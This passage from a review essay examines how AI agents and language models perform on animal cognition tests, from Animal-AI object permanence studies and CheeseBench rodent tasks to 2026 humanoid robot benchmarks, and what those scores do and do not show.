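The children did about as well when the food was hidden as when it was visible, while the heuristic agent did much worse when it was hidden, especially in the cups and the grid. The researchers expected this pattern from a group that has object permanence and a program that lacks it. The children's overall scores rose with age, from 68% at four to 86% at seven, though only three of them were seven.

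The heuristic agent still passed almost half of the hidden-food chick tasks. It steers around any wall in its way, so it probably often came across the food on the other side. Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 did significantly better than the random agents on these tasks, but the heuristic agent passed about twice as many as they did without any memory. The Dreamer scores are therefore not evidence of object permanence.

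### Missing object permanence or poor training

The clearest evidence that a trained agent lacked object permanence is Dreamer 3's performance in the grid. It passed 70% of the tests when the food was visible, almost matching the children, but only 6% when the food was hidden. But Dreamer 3 had trained on all the controls and none of the hidden-food tests, so deep holes were new to it as well as harder to see into.

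Most of the other failures are harder to interpret. All ten agents had trained on the basic tasks, but Dreamer 2 to 5 passed only 9–18% of them, while agents acting at random passed 34%. Dreamer 1, which trained on nothing else, passed 80%. The later training seems to have erased much of what the others had learned. When an agent cannot reliably reach food it can see, its failure to find hidden food is weak evidence that it doesn't remember the food.

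The three-cup scores are the least informative. If the food is in each cup equally often, an agent that climbed into one at random would pass about a third of the tests. No trained agent passed more than 7%, including Dreamer 4, which had trained on some of the hidden-food tests. The agents did just as badly when the walls were transparent or missing, so most of them must have failed before they needed to remember where the food was, perhaps by never getting up the ramp.

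The controls were also easier in ways unrelated to memory. The random agents, which do not respond to what they see, passed about two to three times as many controls as hidden-food tests in all three tasks. Some of the drop in any agent's score therefore comes from the layout, but the layout cannot account for all of Dreamer 3's roughly twelvefold drop in the grid.

The children passed the three-cup control 47.22% of the time, which is what 17 passes in 36 attempts would give. They played only one such task, during the tutorial, when they were still learning to steer, and their score was not significantly different from their hidden-food score. This also leaves the study without a good measure of how hard the three-cup task is for someone who can see the food, though it is no reason to doubt the children's object permanence.

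Voudouris and colleagues concluded that recent advances in deep reinforcement learning did not extend to object permanence, at least with the settings and training courses they used. None of these ten agents demonstrated object permanence, but that is weak evidence that PPO or Dreamer-v3 could not learn it with better training.

### The original 900 tests again

A rerun of the original testbed also suggests that training was a large part of the problem. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025), which shares its main title with an earlier paper by Beyret and colleagues, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained PPO and Dreamer-v3 on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, then tested both on all three variants. The agents had therefore practised on a third of the test configurations, which the 2019 entrants had never seen.

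Dreamer-v3 would have placed 25th out of 64 in the competition, the heuristic agent 27th, an agent acting at random 60th, and plain PPO 61st. Dreamer-v3 did better than chance on food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling, but not on the other six levels. The heuristic agent had an advantage over Dreamer-v3 and PPO because it received the type and distance of the objects in front of it, while they had to work from small colour images.

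The algorithm alone does not explain PPO's low ranking, because both of the top agents in 2019 also used PPO, with customised networks and their own training arenas. Training time alone does not explain it either. The winner, Trrrrr, trained for 70 million steps, but the runner-up, ironbar, used only 20 million, fewer than the 25 million in the rerun. The rerun's training may have included too little practice on each task. The researchers added tasks level by level, and those on causal reasoning appeared only in the last 7 million steps. All 300 configurations shared those steps, so each got about 23,000. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues left better training to later work.

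The new version of the arena was meant for more than competitions. It has buttons that release food, dispensers that work like vending machines, and a tree that drops fruit. Food can ripen, decay, grow or shrink, and signboards can display symbols. The experimenter can hold the agent still at the start of an episode so it has to watch, as the hidden-food tasks require. The developers simplified the lighting and shadows to speed up training. For human players, they added textured walls, a health bar and pass or fail messages, and the player can be a hedgehog, a panda or a pig.

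One experiment with the new button shows how much gradual training can matter. The agent had to press the button to release food and then collect it, much as a rat presses a lever in a conditioning chamber. PPO never learned to press the button when it trained on the full task from the outset. It solved some layouts when it started training right in front of the button and then from further and further away, but still not significantly more than an agent acting at random. Dreamer-v3 learned the task with both kinds of training, and did significantly better with the gradual kind.

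### From testing machines to modelling animals

The button experiment also reflects a wider argument, made by Voudouris, Cheke and Halina (2024) in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, that researchers should use computer models to explain how animals think. In a survey they cite, only 75 of 319 animal behaviour researchers had used such models. Building a model forces researchers to make a theory precise, and can show that a simpler theory predicts the same behaviour. For example, some birds remember what food they hid, where and when, which might mean that they relive the past. Johanni Brea and colleagues simulated birds that replay past events and birds that only link cues with states such as hunger, and both simulations matched the behaviour of real birds.

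The usual objection to simulating an animal test is that the simulation leaves out what made the task difficult. In one study, researchers gave learning algorithms a simulated version of a puzzle box used with Goffin's cockatoos. The birds had to remove a metal disc with their beaks and claws, but the simulation reduced this step to a single yes-or-no variable. A 3D arena preserves more of the task because the agent has to see the food and steer towards it, though it still doesn't have to handle objects as the birds did.

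The 2022 study of children described comparisons with other species as a future step. The 2025 paper lists work with agents and people but none with a non-human animal in the arena, although the researchers designed the controls to be simple enough for primates. Chimpanzees have searched for hidden fruit in a different virtual world, APExplorer 3D, and capuchin monkeys have taken memory tests in virtual environments, but the researchers in those studies did not test computer models there. Comparisons between animals and agents in the Animal-AI environment therefore still depend on animal experiments with real cups and screens.

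### How far simple learning goes

If simple learning explains much of what animals do, an agent might pass animal tests without any concept of an object. In *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) proposed a model of associative learning, later known as A-learning, and argued that it can learn the best behaviour in a wide range of natural situations. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) found it odd that people credit associative learning with superhuman play at Go and chess but often dismiss it as an explanation of flexible behaviour in animals.

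In A-learning, a stimulus gains value from whatever follows it:

change in w(s) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]

Here s is the stimulus, s′ is what comes next, u is inborn value, w is learned value and α is the learning rate. If food has an inborn value of 2 and α is 0.5, a door that leads to food gains a value of 1 the first time, and a path that then leads to the door gains 0.5. Value spreads backwards until the animal has learned a whole chain of steps. A similar rule gives a value, v, to each behaviour in response to each stimulus, and the model chooses a behaviour with probability proportional to e^(βv).

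In a 2021 preprint, Johan Lind and Vera Vinken asked whether associative learning could be the general process behind intelligent behaviour in animals. They predicted that the A-learning model would learn to prefer the larger of two amounts of food if it could tell them apart. According to Donnelly and Keedwell's *Discerning Quantity* (2026), Lind and Vinken drew on the Animal-AI tests but used a text-based simulator. In the quantity test, the model chose between taking the dish with less food and taking the dish with more, so it did not have to see or approach anything.

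Donnelly and Keedwell tested the prediction in the arena. The agent started on a barrier between two pits, one with one piece of food and the other with two, and could enter only one pit per episode. They trained A-learning for 1,000 episodes, ten times for each of six settings. With the best setting, it learned to collect both pieces in eight of the ten runs, but with the others it was unreliable because it tended to repeat whatever route had first led to food. When the choice was between two pieces and three, it did not reliably choose three. A hand-coded agent that headed for the larger number collected both pieces in every episode of the first test, so the sensors apparently provided enough information.

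PPO was no more reliable, and the trained versions tended to favour one side. However, they had trained for only 10,000 steps, compared with 25 million in the rerun of the 900 tests, so this result is weak evidence of how well PPO can perform.

Donnelly and Keedwell attribute A-learning's best result to larger updates and more exploration, which they link to a higher β. Under their formula, a higher β makes the model choose its highest-valued behaviour more often, so exploration is a doubtful explanation. The result is also weaker evidence of a sense of quantity than it looks, because the food in these tests was in the same place in every episode and an agent could collect the larger amount just by learning a route.

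## Language models in the arena and the argument today (2024–2026)

Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2020 that a system trained on text alone might never fully match people in common sense. For *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues at Cambridge tested three language models that accept images as well as text: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. The models attempted the same 40 tasks the children had played, with no special training for the arena.

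Earlier tests of physical common sense in language models mostly used written questions, such as whether to make an outdoor pillow from a trash bag or a tin can. A model may have seen the answer during training. The question also names the objects that matter, whereas in the arena the model has to find them and then act.

### Steering by written command

At each turn, the model received one picture of the arena, along with its current reward and health, and replied with a short script. "Go" moved the agent forwards or backwards by a given number of body lengths, "Turn" rotated it by a given number of degrees, and "Think" let the model describe what it saw and plan its next move. A program carried out the script and sent back a new picture. The model could look back over the current episode but not earlier ones. Its instructions described the objects in the arena, warned of red zones and transparent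 walls, and gave tips on judging distances.

Each model attempted each task three times, for 12 trials per level. The models passed some trials on the two easiest levels, food retrieval and preferences, and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. The children did better at every level. The models never beat the top ten competition agents, although they roughly equalled them on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, where both groups passed very little.

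These scores are imprecise. The 12 trials were four tasks repeated three times each, and the researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so a model that happened to suit one task's layout could pass all three repeats and score 25% for the level.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models pictures and scripts from a successful run on a simple practice level, as a counterpart to the children's introductory video. They tried this only on levels 1 to 3, because scores on the later levels were already close to zero. The added material did not clearly help: GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, Gemini got worse on both, and Claude did slightly worse on level 1 and better on level 2. With so few trials, these changes could easily be due to chance.

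### What the models could not see

The models received no pictures while a script was running, so a model that turned the agent halfway round could miss food a quarter of the way round. In many runs, the agent headed almost straight for the food, just missed it and had to turn back. The arena allows turns only in steps of 6 degrees, so at a distance of 20 units two neighbouring headings are about 2 units apart, twice the width of the agent. The competition agents and the children could correct their course at every time step, but a language model could correct a miss only after the next picture arrived.

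Mecattaf and colleagues also stopped each episode after 30 scripts to save money. This limit hurt the models' performance most in arenas that had several pieces of food or required many small adjustments.

The gaps between pictures matter even more for tests of memory. If food rolls behind a wall while a script runs, the model may see the food in one picture but not in the next. It then has to guess where the food went, which an agent that watched it roll would not have to do. The model also had no command for waiting, although some tasks reward staying still while food approaches.

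Low scores on the object permanence level are therefore weak evidence that these models lacked object permanence. They failed many trials even when the food was in plain view, which suggests that steering was a large part of the problem. Mecattaf and colleagues accepted that controlling the agent might be harder than the reasoning in some tasks, and concluded only that the models "may" lack abilities that children have. They suggested letting models act frame by frame, training them on simple navigation first, and giving them the object permanence battery that includes control tasks.

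No later results on the 40 tasks appear to have been published, so the scores describe models from mid-2024 and can't be assumed to apply to those of 2026. They fit other findings of the time. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* reported that the leading models of that period performed near chance on several classic tests from animal research. Its benchmark presented many tasks both as text and as images, which helps to separate trouble with seeing from trouble with spatial reasoning.

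### Rodent experiments drawn in text

Newer models have taken a different set of animal tests. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine rodent experiments into small grids of text characters, with # for a wall and an arrow for the agent. One is the Morris water maze, in which a mouse swims around a pool to find a hidden platform and learns its location from landmarks. Another is a radial maze with eight arms, four of which contain food. The animal has to collect all the food without revisiting an arm. In the shuttle box, a signal warns of an electric shock, which the animal can avoid by moving to the other compartment in time.

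The model gets the same instructions for all nine tasks. They tell it to maximise its reward and give general advice, such as tracking its position and testing hypotheses, but they don't mention the goal of any task. It can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay still, and can take up to eight actions in each reply. It sees its last five exchanges and can keep up to 500 characters of notes.

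| Agent | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1 |
| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open-weight model | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 |
| Random actions | 38.0 |
| Simple trial-and-error learner | 31.2 |

Four models scored above the rodent figure, but no rodents took these tests. Bugaud used published learning curves to estimate how often trained animals would succeed, and describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points. The animals in the published studies had between 4 and 30 training sessions, while the models started with none.

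The scoring also favours the models. Bugaud showed each task in three ways (a map from above, a close-up around the agent and a rough first-person view) and counted each model's best result for each task. Using only the map lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 is only 7.8 points ahead of the rodent estimate, so its lead may depend on counting the best of the three results.

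The water maze has a more basic flaw, because the "hidden" platform appears on the map as a symbol. A simple route-finding program that reads the map reaches it every time without learning anything about landmarks. The star maze also marks its goal, so a model can succeed at both tasks by reading the map, without the spatial learning that the original experiments measured.

The radial maze gives stronger evidence of progress. An agent has to keep track of where it has been over 20 or more steps. No open-weight model passed more than 10% of the trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed them all. Rodents pass an estimated 70%. All the models had the same instructions and the same small space for notes, so the interface alone does not explain the earlier failures. But each result rests on only ten trials per view.

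The ranking was reversed in the shuttle box. Most of the proprietary models succeeded in 10–40% of trials. One of the open-weight models succeeded in 95%, and the simple trial-and-error learner, which scored zero in the mazes, succeeded in all of them. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models were too cautious about acting early on, but did not test this explanation.

The interface still had a large effect. When Bugaud varied the instructions, the amount of history and the number of actions per reply, one small model's average score ranged from 20% to 57%. Bugaud therefore treats each score as a measurement of the model and its interface together. These comparisons are noisy, with only 15 trials per task, but the range is wider than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best open-weight model.

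### The case for a comparative science of AI

Researchers who study animals have long experience with tests that make a mind look better or worse than it is. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI researchers should borrow methods from animal research. They start from the idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if those systems are organised in the right way. On this view, researchers need experiments suited to computers to find out whether computers are among these systems.

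They use dogs to show how a test can hide an ability. In early studies, an experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, and other tests now suggest that they have this ability, called object permanence. Language models have had a similar problem with arithmetic. They process text in chunks called tokens, which may split a long number in awkward places. The models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

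The opposite mistake is named after Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its owner. Voudouris and colleagues compare the horse with image classifiers that recognise objects very accurately until someone changes the picture in ways too small for a person to notice. They want experimenters to control for other explanations when a system succeeds and to allow for its limits when it fails.

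Both warnings apply to the tests above. In the 2024 arena trials, clumsy steering may have hidden some of the models' abilities, and the visible platform in CheeseBench may have led to models being credited with spatial learning they did not do.

The dog studies also raise an objection to using animal tests on machines. Mecattaf and colleagues saw it as a strength that the arena's tasks came from experiments already validated on people and animals. But a test that works for one species can mislead about another, as the container did with dogs, and a language model differs from a child far more than a dog does. Researchers would have to validate each task again for language models, for example with control tasks.

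Prior knowledge is another difficulty. The water maze and the radial maze are among the best-known experiments in psychology, and language models' training data very probably includes descriptions of them. A model that recognises the layout may be able to work out what to do before exploring, which a rat cannot do. The 2019 tasks are also public now, so a fair test of a current model would need new ones. Models also have no equivalent of hunger. An animal may ignore food because it is full or frightened, whereas a model only has an instruction to maximise a number.

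These objections affect how researchers should build the tests, but they don't weaken the case for control tasks. Researchers outside the Animal-AI group also support such methods. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar argument in a 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. According to the abstract of the talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, AI systems have beaten people on many benchmarks of humanlike abilities but still struggle with real tasks that need those abilities. Mitchell thought this might be partly because AI researchers had neglected the experimental methods used with babies and animals.

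### Whether common sense must come first

The project's other claim, that animal-like common sense should be built first, has fared worse. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists recent achievements of language models, including a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest, and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow. It also lists Levent Alpöge's formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The arena trials of 2024, apparently the only ones published, did not show that a language model could reliably find hidden food.

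This shows only that developers did not have to establish such abilities first, and the newer models may still have them. It is strong evidence against treating these abilities as a necessary early stage in reaching advanced reasoning. Shanahan and colleagues' narrower warning was about common sense, and success in mathematics and programming is barely relevant to it.

The models of 2026 are also not a test of what text alone can achieve. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted at MIT, points out that agents such as Claude grew out of language models but now handle other kinds of data as well. Images and practice at using tools may have supplied some of the contact with a world that Shanahan and colleagues thought was missing. But they had recommended that this contact come before language, and it did not.

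Shanahan has since written, in his overview *Large Language Models*, that he "would not have anticipated" GPT-3's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples and continue it in a system trained to predict the next word. This is notable because the 2020 article had asked for agents that could solve a new task after a few attempts without further training. In admitting his surprise, Shanahan does not retract the claim that human language rests on a grasp of objects, space and cause, which may still be true of people.

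In a 2025 article, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue for better experiments but do not say what engineers should build first. Halina's 2024 article with Voudouris and Cheke was mainly about using computer models to explain animals. These researchers now advocate only the methodological part of the original programme.

### Acting in the physical world

A weaker claim remains, that an agent needs physical common sense, however acquired, to act among real objects. Some roboticists doubted that language models could help much with this. The forum post *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes Rodney Brooks, a robotics professor emeritus at MIT, as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

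Results from late 2026 make that hard to accept as a prediction about language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks in which a model controls a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, the model practises five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

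In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. Two years earlier, models had often failed to roll a ball into food they could see. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and the robot's controls may account for much of the change. Anthropic found that earlier models' success depended heavily on how it connected them to a robot. They mostly failed when they controlled its joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller.

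The same models did very badly at some household jobs. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Handling a plate or a limp shirt takes fine control as well as an understanding of objects, so these failures don't prove that the models lack common sense, just as a child's failure to push the hook-shaped block didn't prove that the child lacked it. Artificial Analysis also let the models practise each type of task, so its test is less strict than the hidden tests of 2019.

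Some tests on real robots come closer to the animal experiments. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF gave GPT-6.2 Astra control of a two-armed robot for 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In one, the robot had to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, like the string-pulling tasks psychologists give to apes. In another, it had to find a marker pen covered by another object. The model succeeded in 41.2% of attempts overall, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. Without control tasks, finding the pen doesn't show whether the model remembered a hidden object or just searched well.

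Robots can also learn particular jobs without a general understanding of objects. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator says he had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch. Robots managed them with cameras alone, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. This is training on the test task, which the Animal-AI organisers wanted to avoid. It may be enough for a factory, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to handle situations nobody had demonstrated.

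General-purpose models may now be more promising for controlling robots than specialized systems. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Part of the remaining difficulty is visual perception. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent answers over repeated tries and four close variants of each question, the average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

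For a robot, such lapses add up. If a job has 20 steps and each independently succeeds 97% of the time, the whole job succeeds only about 54% of the time. However, Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples closer to physical common sense. One asks whether two more books would fit on a shelf, and another asks whether the chains on a horse-drawn plough are bearing its weight. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 got both wrong on all three attempts. The examples were picked for display, so they show that such errors occur but not how common they are. Humanity's First Exam provides little evidence on this point, because only 16 of its 544 questions deal with basic physics,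 gravity and object permanence, and a model answers them without moving or finding anything.
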